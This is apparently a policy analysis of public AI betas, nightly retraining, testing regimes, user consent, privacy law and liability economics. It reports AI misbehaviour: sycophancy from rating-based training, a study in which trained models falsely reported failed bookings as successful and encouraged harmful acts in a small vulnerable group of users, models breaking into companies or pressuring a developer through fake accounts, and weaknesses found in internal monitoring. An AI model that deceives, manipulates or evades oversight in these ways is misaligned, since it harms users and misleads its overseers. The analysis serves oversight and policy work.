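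OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

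Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, compared their reactions with those of other users, and found that the trial users liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that could confirm their impression. It released the update because of the user trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

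A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped OpenAI find the fault, which was that the model sought users' approval too much. The training reward and the trial's measure of success both depended on that approval. More users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the answers, but finding the fault required people to judge whether the answers deserved approval.

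OpenAI spotted the problem within two days of the full release. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to add an "alpha" stage for users who want to give direct feedback. The alpha stage will help only if OpenAI asks those users for more than a rating.

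### A live trial of training for hearts

Han and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about real users because they varied the weight on only one of the three rewards. They trained three versions of Meta's model and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
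| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase meant only about 28 more for every 100,000 replies. Training for hearts made the model more cheerful but less helpful, and its safety score also fell. The model said goodbye more often, sometimes repeatedly while the user was still typing, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

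The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user may be lonely or distressed and uncritical warmth can do the most harm. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues recommend using the milder setting and checking hearts alongside separate measures of accuracy and safety. Their results support that advice, although even the milder setting reduced helpfulness somewhat.

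### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback could produce worse behaviour than flattery. They started with a small Llama model that had already been through safety training, and used other AI models to play the users. These simulated users discussed personal problems as if in therapy, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about a risky action, or raised political questions. In each setting, some or all of them rewarded harmful answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the users' positive and negative ratings, then ran another round.

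Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking software had failed, because they could not see the error and gave better ratings. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who already wanted that encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, but treated nearly everyone else properly. An inspector who read 100 random conversations from such a model would expect to see two with vulnerable users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

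Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, improved some test scores but didn't remove much of the harm. They also had another AI model discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking exercise, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

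The experiment's main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues designed them to reward bad answers and acknowledge that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The 2% is also an assumption, since nobody has measured how many real users would reward such behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists and the model can recognise its members.

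The same team got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest support from real people is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings could make a model better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. A full replication would be hard to justify because it would expose vulnerable people to a model that was learning to manipulate them. Meta's trial with hearts produced much milder faults, such as forced cheerfulness and unnecessary goodbyes, but its researchers also kept a safety reward in place and did not look for harm to a small group.

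### Using the same conversations to improve safeguards

Developers can reply that early users' conversations also help them make models safer. A log may contain a jailbreak that no tester had tried, or a harmless medical question that the model refused. Specialists can write the correct response to each, add it to the training data, and use the same logs to improve filters and monitors. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. The incidents with its long-running internal model in 2026 also led to new tests and a new monitor.

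This is a strong argument for keeping and studying some of the conversations, but a weaker one for training on users' ratings, because people seldom reward a refusal. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized correct refusals. Filtering such examples out of its training data helped little, and they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Direct evidence that early users' ratings have made a model refuse more accurately is hard to find, whereas Meta measured a loss of safety in its trial when hearts counted for more.

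To improve its safeguards, a developer needs people, or a well-tested automated judge, to decide what the model should have done in each difficult conversation. The developer can learn about new attacks from a large group of users but train on only the small share of conversations that reviewers have corrected.

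## When a retrained model must be tested again

A safety test covers one version of a model, and each round of training on users' conversations creates a new one. The new version usually behaves much like the old one, but not always. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, was an update to a model already in use. Fully testing every small change would be wasteful, but without any further tests, users would end up with a model that nobody had examined. The main laws on frontier models leave developers to judge which changes are large enough to matter.

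### California: the developer's own definition

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The California Legislature did not define that phrase, but section 22757.12(a)(6) requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. New York's amended act has the same provision, as Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

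A developer could base its definition on test scores, the amount of extra training or a new product name. A definition based on the name would never cover a model that changes every night under the same name. A large developer must follow its own framework but can rewrite it, and then has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. It could therefore loosen its definition up to 30 days before explaining why.

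Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so they have no definition to follow. The law also doesn't specify which "existing" model to use for comparison. A developer may never find a substantial change if it compares each version with the previous day's, but it might find one within weeks if it compares each version with the one in its last report. New York's financial regulator could settle this by making a rule.

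### The European Union: one model, many versions

The European Commission treats all versions of a developer's own model as one model, so the original duties continue after retraining and no new set begins. It expects developers of the most capable models to assess risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The Commission generally treats another company that modifies a model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the limit is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For the most capable class, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or about a sixth of the limit in this example. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)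 stresses that the one-third test never applies to the original developer.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly altered the abilities of open-weight models with modest datasets and far less than a third of the original computing power, which is the Commission's threshold. The Commission calls this threshold indicative and expects few modifications to reach it at present. A night of training on beta conversations would fall far below it, even if it changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

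The Code of Practice applies a stricter rule, based on the safety case, to a developer's own changes. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and better testing methods. If the cause is a deliberate change that the signatory plans to release, it must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before the release, though it may reuse any earlier work that still applies.

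Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable one will reach the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

That last exception partly limits drift, because a developer can't use the previous version as the reference unless that version has completed the full assessment. However, a version that qualifies as similarly safe can complete the assessment without outside evaluators, and the Code does not expressly stop it from becoming the next reference. Since minor gains in ability don't count, the standard of comparison could rise gradually over several rounds. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

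### Kwon and Casper's argument

Kwon and Casper, writing about models that companies use internally, argue that one-time assessment, which suits products that come in distinct versions, fails for systems that change continuously. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be substantially different, yet the company has disclosed nothing because it classed each change as immaterial. A single assessed system can also split into several variants that develop separately.

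They make the same criticism of the EU Code, since the developer decides which changes are material. A regulator has a good answer, which is that the Code's test is whether the justification in the last report still holds, so a developer should consider all the changes since that report together. But a regulator can make this argument only if it knows about the changes, and it depends on the developer to report them.

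Part of their case is a contrast with public products, whose customers want stable versions and whose faults draw attention from users, researchers and journalists. The point about stability is weak for betas, because a beta label warns customers to expect changes, and Cursor's coding model can change several times a day. The point about outside attention is stronger, because people outside the company can test a beta and complain about it. But they may not notice if the model gradually refuses fewer requests, particularly if its name stays the same.

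The argument about one-time assessment therefore applies almost fully to public betas, while the argument about secrecy applies only partly. In one respect, California scrutinizes betas less regularly than internal models, because the periodic risk summaries that large developers send the state cover only internal use.

### Thirty days of retraining

Suppose a developer fully tests version 0 of a model and opens it as a public beta. Each night the developer trains a new version on that day's conversations, so version 30 goes live on day 30. A full test takes three weeks. If testers begin testing version 1 on day 1, they finish on day 22, when users already have version 22.

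Suppose too that the training slowly weakens the model's refusals. Version 0 answers 2% of a set of dangerous requests, and that rate rises by 0.2 percentage points with each new version. By day 30 the model answers 8% of the requests, four times the original rate.

| Rule | Result in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully test every version before release | The first retrained version reaches users on day 22 | Faults outside the tests |
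| Fully test every 30 days | Results for version 30 arrive on day 51 | Anything that happens between tests |
| Run a short test nightly, and a full test if behaviour passes a limit | A full test starts on day 6, or never, depending on the comparison | Behaviour that the short test does not measure |
| Approve the retraining procedure in advance | Retraining continues as long as the developer follows the procedure | Effects that nobody foresaw when approving it |

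Testing every version would end daily retraining. Each version is trained on users' conversations with the previous one, so the developer could not begin the next round until the current version had passed and reached users. At three weeks per test, thirty rounds would take at least 630 days, about 21 months. Safety repairs would also wait three weeks, which could leave users with a fault that the developer already knew how to fix.

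A fixed schedule costs much less, but its results are out of date when they arrive. If nightly training continued during the scheduled test, users would have version 51 by the time the results for version 30 arrived, and version 51 would answer 12.2% of the dangerous requests. The developer could avoid this by pausing the retraining until the test was over. Under the Code's six-month interval, the developer could release about 180 versions between reports if it judged none of the changes material.

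How well a behaviour limit works depends on the version used for comparison. Suppose a developer must order a full test when the share of dangerous requests a model answers rises by more than one percentage point, and that share rises by 0.2 points each night. Comparing each version with the previous night's would never trigger a test, but comparing it with version 0 would trigger one on day 6, when the total rise reaches 1.2 points.

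The short test also has to be large enough. With 1,000 requests, chance alone can move a measured rate of 2% by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction, so the alarm might come several days early or late. The developer would need about 40,000 fresh requests for each version to distinguish a single night's change of 0.2 points from chance. The developer would also have to investigate false alarms. Checking 20 kinds of behaviour every night for 30 nights means 600 comparisons, which would produce about six false alarms if the false alarm rate were 1%.

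The limit with a fixed comparison does best in this example partly because the example assumes someone thought to measure refusals. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so a limit on its existing scores might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. A developer could combine nightly checks against version 0 with an occasional full test of a frozen version, including open-ended attempts to find new faults. Kwon and Casper also suggest keeping auditable records of every modification, which would help investigators find the night a fault began.

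### How US regulators approve changes to medical software in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the agency approve some changes in advance, as part of its review of the device.

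The manufacturer submits what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining on new patient data to improve accuracy or accepting images from a new model of scanner
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against pass marks set beforehand, and telling users about the update
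- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Once the FDA has authorised a manufacturer's plan for changing a model, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. These plans are optional, according to FDA slides on the guidance, which the agency reissued in August 2025.

The agency recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider plans for software that retrains itself automatically, and suggests clear limits on these updates. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If a retrained version falls short of the pass mark, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Departing from the plan generally breaks the law, and the agency can seek a court order or seize the devices.

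The rules also prevent a series of small, unreviewed changes from shifting the standard that new devices are compared with, as could happen if each version were compared with the last. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later review.

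### Whether advance approval could work for general models

A medical device has an intended use, and changes made under a plan must stay within it. The FDA finds most changes to a device's approved uses difficult to judge in advance. Doctors can also use a biopsy to check whether software that looks for skin cancer is right. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its tasks often have no agreed right answer. A plan to retrain such a model every night on whatever users rate highly would be poor by the FDA's standards, because it specifies neither the change in behaviour nor a test that could show the change was safe.

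Advance approval is more promising for narrow changes. A developer might propose to retrain a model's refusals only on conversations that specialists had corrected, for at most 30 rounds. Each version would have to pass tests that compared it with version 0 on requests kept out of training. A failed test would stop the releases, and the plan would not cover a new tool or a different source of data. Reviewers would examine one procedure instead of 30 versions, though they would still need occasional full tests to check that the procedure worked.

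Developers could include such a plan in documents they write under existing rules, but those rules don't give anyone the job of approving it. Under the EU Code, developers are already asked to describe in general terms how they intend to develop a model over the next six months, and the AI Office could ask them to add limits and pass marks. In California, a large developer could write the plan into its framework, and the attorney general could enforce it. In both places the developer would still choose its own pass marks, whereas the FDA can refuse to authorise a plan whose tests are too weak.

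## Consent and protection for early users

People who try an unfinished model make two decisions, often with a single click. They accept the risk that the model will give bad advice or damage their files, and they let the developer keep their conversations and train on them. Someone could reasonably agree to one and refuse the other. Recital 141 of the EU AI Act also separates consent to take part in a real-world test from consent to the use of one's personal data.

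### The EU's rules for real-world tests

The AI Act has a consent procedure for trials of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The procedure does not cover chatbots in general, but it could cover a chatbot that a company offers for a high-risk purpose.

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a developer that wants to test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market must send a test plan to a national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test can last six months, and the developer can add another six by notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the developer must be able to reverse the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test.

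Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, the developer must tell participants before the test what it is for, how long they will take part, what inconvenience to expect, how to have the AI system's decisions reversed and whom to contact. The developer must also date and document their consent and give them a copy. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Leaving does not affect anything the developer has already done.

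Developers have little reason to use this procedure yet. The law firm CMS notes that the EU has delayed its rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Until then, a developer can usually put such a system on the market without meeting most of the requirements that a test would let it postpone.

Extending Article 61 to chatbot betas would be easy, since developers could explain the trial on the sign-up page and email each user a dated record of consent. Article 60 would be harder to apply because it limits testing to twelve months and requires that a system's outputs be reversible. Google kept the beta label on Gmail for five years, and no developer can reverse medical advice that a user has already followed.

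### Why product trials fall outside research ethics rules

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), known as the Common Rule, offers similar protection to people who take part in research. It normally requires an ethics board to approve the study and participants to give informed consent. But it covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and it defines research as work "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that pays for its own beta to improve its own product is usually outside the rule on both counts.

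| | EU tests of high-risk systems | US Common Rule | Typical chatbot beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | National authority | Ethics board | None |
| Consent | Specific to the test, dated and documented | Informed, with some exceptions | Acceptance of general terms |
| Leaving | At any time, with deletion of personal data on request | At any time | At any time, but the developer may keep past conversations |
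| Time limit | Six months, plus six | Depends on the approved study | None |

The gap became controversial in 2014, when Facebook published a study in which it had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. In a statement on Retraction Watch, the journal's editors said that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but they were concerned that its data collection might not have fully respected informed consent. Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) describes an argument to regulators that psychological experiments on consumers without consent or oversight can be a deceptive and unfair trade practice. If so, consumer law could apply to some of the trials that research rules don't cover.

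Ethics boards are not a complete safeguard. University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI bots on Reddit to study how the bots changed people's opinions. They also altered the experiment without telling their ethics board, according to *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025).

Medical researchers normally ask volunteers for consent only after laboratory work has given some idea of the risks and a review board has judged them reasonable. A developer that has not tested its model can tell beta users little except that it may fail. Informed consent therefore depends on testing and cannot replace it, even for users who are happy to take risks.

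### Lawful grounds for training on conversations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, including in unreleased models. According to the text on ETO Agora, the AI Act leaves data protection law in force, so a developer that relies on the Act's exemption for pre-market testing must still comply with the GDPR.

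A developer that wants to train on users' questions could ask for consent, which users must be able to refuse and later withdraw. It could instead argue that the training is necessary to perform its contract with the user, but this is hard to defend when the chatbot can answer a question without training on it. Developers therefore often rely on "legitimate interest", which does not require consent.

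A company that relies on legitimate interest as its legal ground for using personal data must meet three conditions. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, sets out these conditions for data taken from websites. The same conditions apply to beta conversations. Improving a model easily qualifies as a legitimate interest. It is harder to show that the developer needs users' conversations if invented ones, or those of willing volunteers, would do. The balance between the developer's interests and users' interests depends partly on what users expect, so a clear notice before the first message helps the developer much more than a paragraph deep in its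 terms.

Processing data about health, religion and other sensitive subjects requires explicit consent or another narrow exception, so legitimate interest alone is not enough. Chatbot users often raise these subjects, and a filter will not catch every mention.

EU governments want to make the general rule more favourable to developers. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the position includes a new article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The article is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb objected that a September draft would also cover old chats and people who had never been an AI company's customers.

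Regulators can influence these decisions before a launch. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which the Irish regulator reviews AI products for privacy, rather than dangerous abilities, before they reach the European market. The regulator supervises many large technology companies for the EU.

### Objecting and deleting

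When a developer relies on legitimate interest, users can object to the use of their data and ask the developer to erase it. Deleting a stored conversation is simple and keeps it out of future training, but removing its effect from a finished model is much harder. Training on one conversation slightly changes a vast number of weights, and later training changes them again. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once the model has been trained.

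The most reliable way to remove a conversation from a trained model is to return to a version from before the training on that conversation and retrain without it. If a developer retrains nightly and a user asks on day 30 to remove a conversation from day 3, the developer would have to return to the version in use on day 3 and repeat 27 rounds of training. Even that might not remove every trace, because the later conversations were with models already trained on the deleted one. A developer can instead train the model to stop repeating the information, which takes less computation but does not prove that the information is gone.

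It is also unclear whether the right to erasure applies to the weights at all. The GDPR does not cover anonymous models, and under a 2024 EDPB opinion, a model is anonymous only if anyone trying to extract personal data from it would be very unlikely to succeed.

A waiting period would help more than a better deletion procedure. If a developer held conversations for 30 days before training on them, users could change their minds and delete their data before it was used. The model would improve more slowly, especially at a company that retrains as often as Cursor.

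### Default settings

Most users never change a default, so it largely determines whose conversations a developer can use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had these terms in late 2025:

| Developer | Consumer chatbot | Business customers and developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default |
| Anthropic | Trains unless the user switches the setting off | No training by default |
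| Google | Trains unless the user turns off saved activity | No training on paid API use, but free use may serve to improve products |

Meta trained on conversations with its assistant and let Europeans object, but offered Americans no general opt-out. OpenAI and Anthropic let users opt out, but if a user who had opted out rated an answer, the company could still train on the whole conversation. This exception matters most in a beta, where the developer asks users for ratings.

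Preview users often had weaker protection than paying customers. Google offered experimental models through its free API. Outside Europe, the API's terms let Google use prompts to improve its products and let human reviewers read them. Selected business partners can negotiate their own terms, but members of the public who try a free preview must accept the standard ones.

Human review of conversations is a separate intrusion that users may not expect. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays contractors to do this. It adds that a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court requires the company that collects the data to tell users.

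These rights are nearly useless while a developer stays anonymous, because users have nobody to send an objection to. Anonymity is a further problem for businesses because, as The Next Web pointed out during the Ox Alpha release, European law requires them to have a contract with a named data processor and to assess where the data goes. Users could not turn to OpenRouter instead, since it said that it only passed requests on. SiliconANGLE noted that Z.ai, then the suspected developer, had been on a US trade restriction list since January 2025 under its former name. Companies sending the developer their code had no way to take that into account. A trial under Article 61 could not be anonymous, because participants must receive the provider's contact details.

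### What a beta label changes

A beta label tells users to expect faults, which can affect what they may reasonably rely on. The label does much less to remove the developer's legal responsibility, especially in Europe.

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content gives consumers remedies when software falls short of what they could reasonably expect. It also covers free services that collect personal data for purposes beyond running the service, which would include most betas that train on conversations. A company is not responsible for a shortcoming if it specifically told the consumer about it and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. Putting the word "beta" on a start page does not meet this test, because it doesn't identify a specific shortcoming or get the consumer's separate acceptance. A developer could meet the test only for faults it had looked for and found, such as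 unreliable arithmetic.

The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Companies cannot use contract terms to exclude their liability under the directive for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It is less clear whether a chatbot's wrong answer makes the software defective, because the directive does not treat information itself as a product.

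American courts have given disclaimers more weight, though not always enough to protect the company. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong. The case was easy for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the false statement. But the court's reasoning is awkward, because it let a warning that Walters never saw help defeat his claim.

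In the same year, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had been using Autopilot, whose steering feature Tesla labelled as a beta. Tesla owed about $243 million, including punitive damages, and said it would appeal. Cars are more obviously dangerous than chatbots, so the case is only a rough guide, but it shows that a beta label and a careless user will not necessarily protect a company when the victim is someone other than the user.

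### People who never agreed

Beta users also share information about other people. Someone who asks how to support a depressed friend gives the developer health information about the friend, who has the same GDPR rights but no account through which to exercise them. AI agents with access to email make the problem much larger. If 10,000 beta users each connected an inbox with messages from 200 people, the developer could receive messages from up to two million people who had not consented.

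Several companies planned to train on this kind of data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR and seriously intrudes on both users and non-users. The companies have promised not to do it. The regulator also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, but that right is little use to someone who does not know that a friend has connected an agent.

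A model's actions can harm other outsiders. The companies that Claude models broke into during security tests in 2026 had not agreed to take part, and neither had the software developer whom Mythos 5 pressured through fake accounts. A user may also deliberately use a model to harm someone. The EU has banned one such use, making intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* and CMS, and Article 60 of the AI Act does not exempt tests from the Act's prohibitions.

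*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments from the Zurich experiment, points out that ethics rules built on individual consent may miss damage to a community and its norms. Even if everyone who replied to a bot had consented, other members would still have been reading a forum where they could no longer assume that the arguments came from people.

Article 60 partly protects outsiders by making developers liable for any damage their tests cause, whether or not the victim took part. Users' consent does not protect outsiders. A programmer trying a beta agent can accept the risk of losing an afternoon's work, and a developer that explains such faults clearly may reasonably test less for them. But the programmer cannot accept risks on behalf of the owners of other computers the agent might reach, so the developer has to test for that danger before giving the programmer access.

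## Arguments and economic models for and against a legal duty

Harm to people who never agreed to the risk is also the main economic argument for a legal duty to test. A developer keeps the revenue from an early release, while other people may bear most of the damage if it goes wrong. One reply is that the law need not require tests because courts can make the developer pay for the damage afterwards. Even when victims can trace the harm and the developer can pay, this deters a risky release only if managers expected to pay damages when they chose the release date.

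### Competition and lapsed pledges

Competition gives developers a further reason to cut testing short, because a company that tests for an extra month may lose customers to rivals that don't. Some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, shows that METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a week less than with GPT-5. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These figures cover different evaluators and risks. The testers' complaints about having less time are harder to dismiss, since testers know what they had to leave out. A legal minimum would stop developers from gaining an advantage by testing less, but only among companies the law covers.

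Voluntary pledges have also given way to competition. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Even before then, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals failed to match them, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

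Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to report on overall risk every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

The old policy would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop if a model reached a danger threshold, so the company had a reason not to declare that one had. A statute would create the same incentive if it let developers decide whether their own models had reached a threshold.

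### Objections to a duty

**Immature tests.** When Anthropic (2026) explained the new policy, it said that evaluation science could not yet give decisive answers. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. This objection is stronger against an approval system than against a duty to test, because a regulator needs a fairly clear result to approve or refuse a release, while a developer can respond to an inconclusive one by tightening safeguards or running another test.

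Critics say regulation could stifle innovation, according to *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026). Delaying a release for testing is especially harmful when the model can help defenders find security flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview did. A law could reduce this harm by giving vetted defenders early access under tight controls, although such controls did not stop outsiders from gaining access to Mythos Preview.

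**Fixed costs.** A $5 million test adds 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, but 50% to the cost of one that took $10 million. Belfield answers that a threshold based on computing power confines the duty to a few very large companies, which would spend only a small part of their budgets on compliance. He assumed that each company would train a frontier model only once or twice a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so companies may now have to pay for tests more often. A threshold also works less well if small models become dangerous.

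Large developers may have a commercial motive for supporting regulation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights erode their lead. That is a good reason to examine who drafted a rule and whom it exempts, but the danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a justified rule.

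**Foreign and open-weight developers.** Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in December 2026. Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it passed such a law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A large market such as the EU has more leverage because a developer that refuses to comply loses more customers. Even there, officials can do little about a foreign developer that publishes weights and has no local revenue or office. They could still regulate local companies that host the model or build products on it. This would protect those companies' customers but would not stop a criminal who has downloaded the model.

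**Use inside companies.** If a duty begins when the first outsider gets access, a developer can postpone it by keeping the model in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model used for AI research could insert flaws into code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Outsiders see little of this internal use. California and the EU Code call for some reporting on it but, the paper notes, do not specify what developers should disclose. The paper proposes that developers report what internal models can do, how long they work without human direction, how staff monitor them and who may use them, with sensitive details going only to regulators or auditors. Outside scrutiny can also help. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring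 found several new weaknesses. The possibility of delay is therefore a better argument for extending a duty to internal use than for having no duty.

### A model in which testing needs liability

Economists have tried to work out which rules would correct developers' incentives. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer over two periods. The developer first chooses how novel to make its product. A more novel product is more useful, but its effects on the public are less certain. In the first period, the developer either sells the product to everyone or tries it on a tiny group, which reveals the harm exactly. In the second period, it either sells the product to everyone or withdraws it.

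The developer is harmed by the product's side effects like any member of the public, but ignores the harm to everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full release would earn the developer 100 units, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that 100 people, including the developer, would each lose 10,000 units. Otherwise nobody loses anything. The developer's expected loss is 10 units, so it releases without a test, even though the expected loss to all 100 people is 1,000 units and a test would be better for society.

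A compulsory test alone does not stop a developer from selling a harmful product. If the test reveals a harm of 50 units per person, the developer still gains 50 by selling, while the public loses far more. A regulator with the power to refuse approval could prevent that sale. But the developer would still design products that were too risky, because other people would share the losses from those the regulator approved.

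Full liability solves both problems, because a developer that must compensate everyone it harms has the same incentives as society. But real companies can pay only limited damages. If the developer in the example can pay no more than its revenue of 100 units, a 1-in-1,000 disaster adds only 0.1 units to its expected costs, so it again releases without testing.

Guerreiro and colleagues found that capped liability works when combined with a compulsory test. Before the test, the developer faces only a tiny chance of having to pay damages, and it could afford them. After the test, it knows how much harm the product would cause. If the harm is large enough to reach the cap, the damages would take all its revenue, so it withdraws the product. Because the developer expects this, it also chooses the right degree of novelty. The combination gives the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile, but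 it wastes some time on products that are safe enough to release immediately.

### Why the 2026 version favours approval

The later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), reaches a different conclusion. It leaves out the choice of novelty and assumes that developers are more optimistic about harm than the regulator, who cannot observe how optimistic each developer is.

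In this case, liability fails even without a cap, because a developer that expects no harm expects to pay no damages. A tax based on expected harm also fails, because the right tax depends on the developer's beliefs, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. The best policy, which doesn't require anyone to know what the developer believes, is a compulsory beta test, after which the regulator allows or forbids a wider release.

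In this version, the compulsory test includes a limit on the number of beta users. A larger beta is more likely to reveal something, but it also causes more harm if the product is bad. Without this requirement, the developer either skips the beta or runs one that is too large, because outsiders bear much of the harm. A duty that began only at general availability would leave that choice to the developer.

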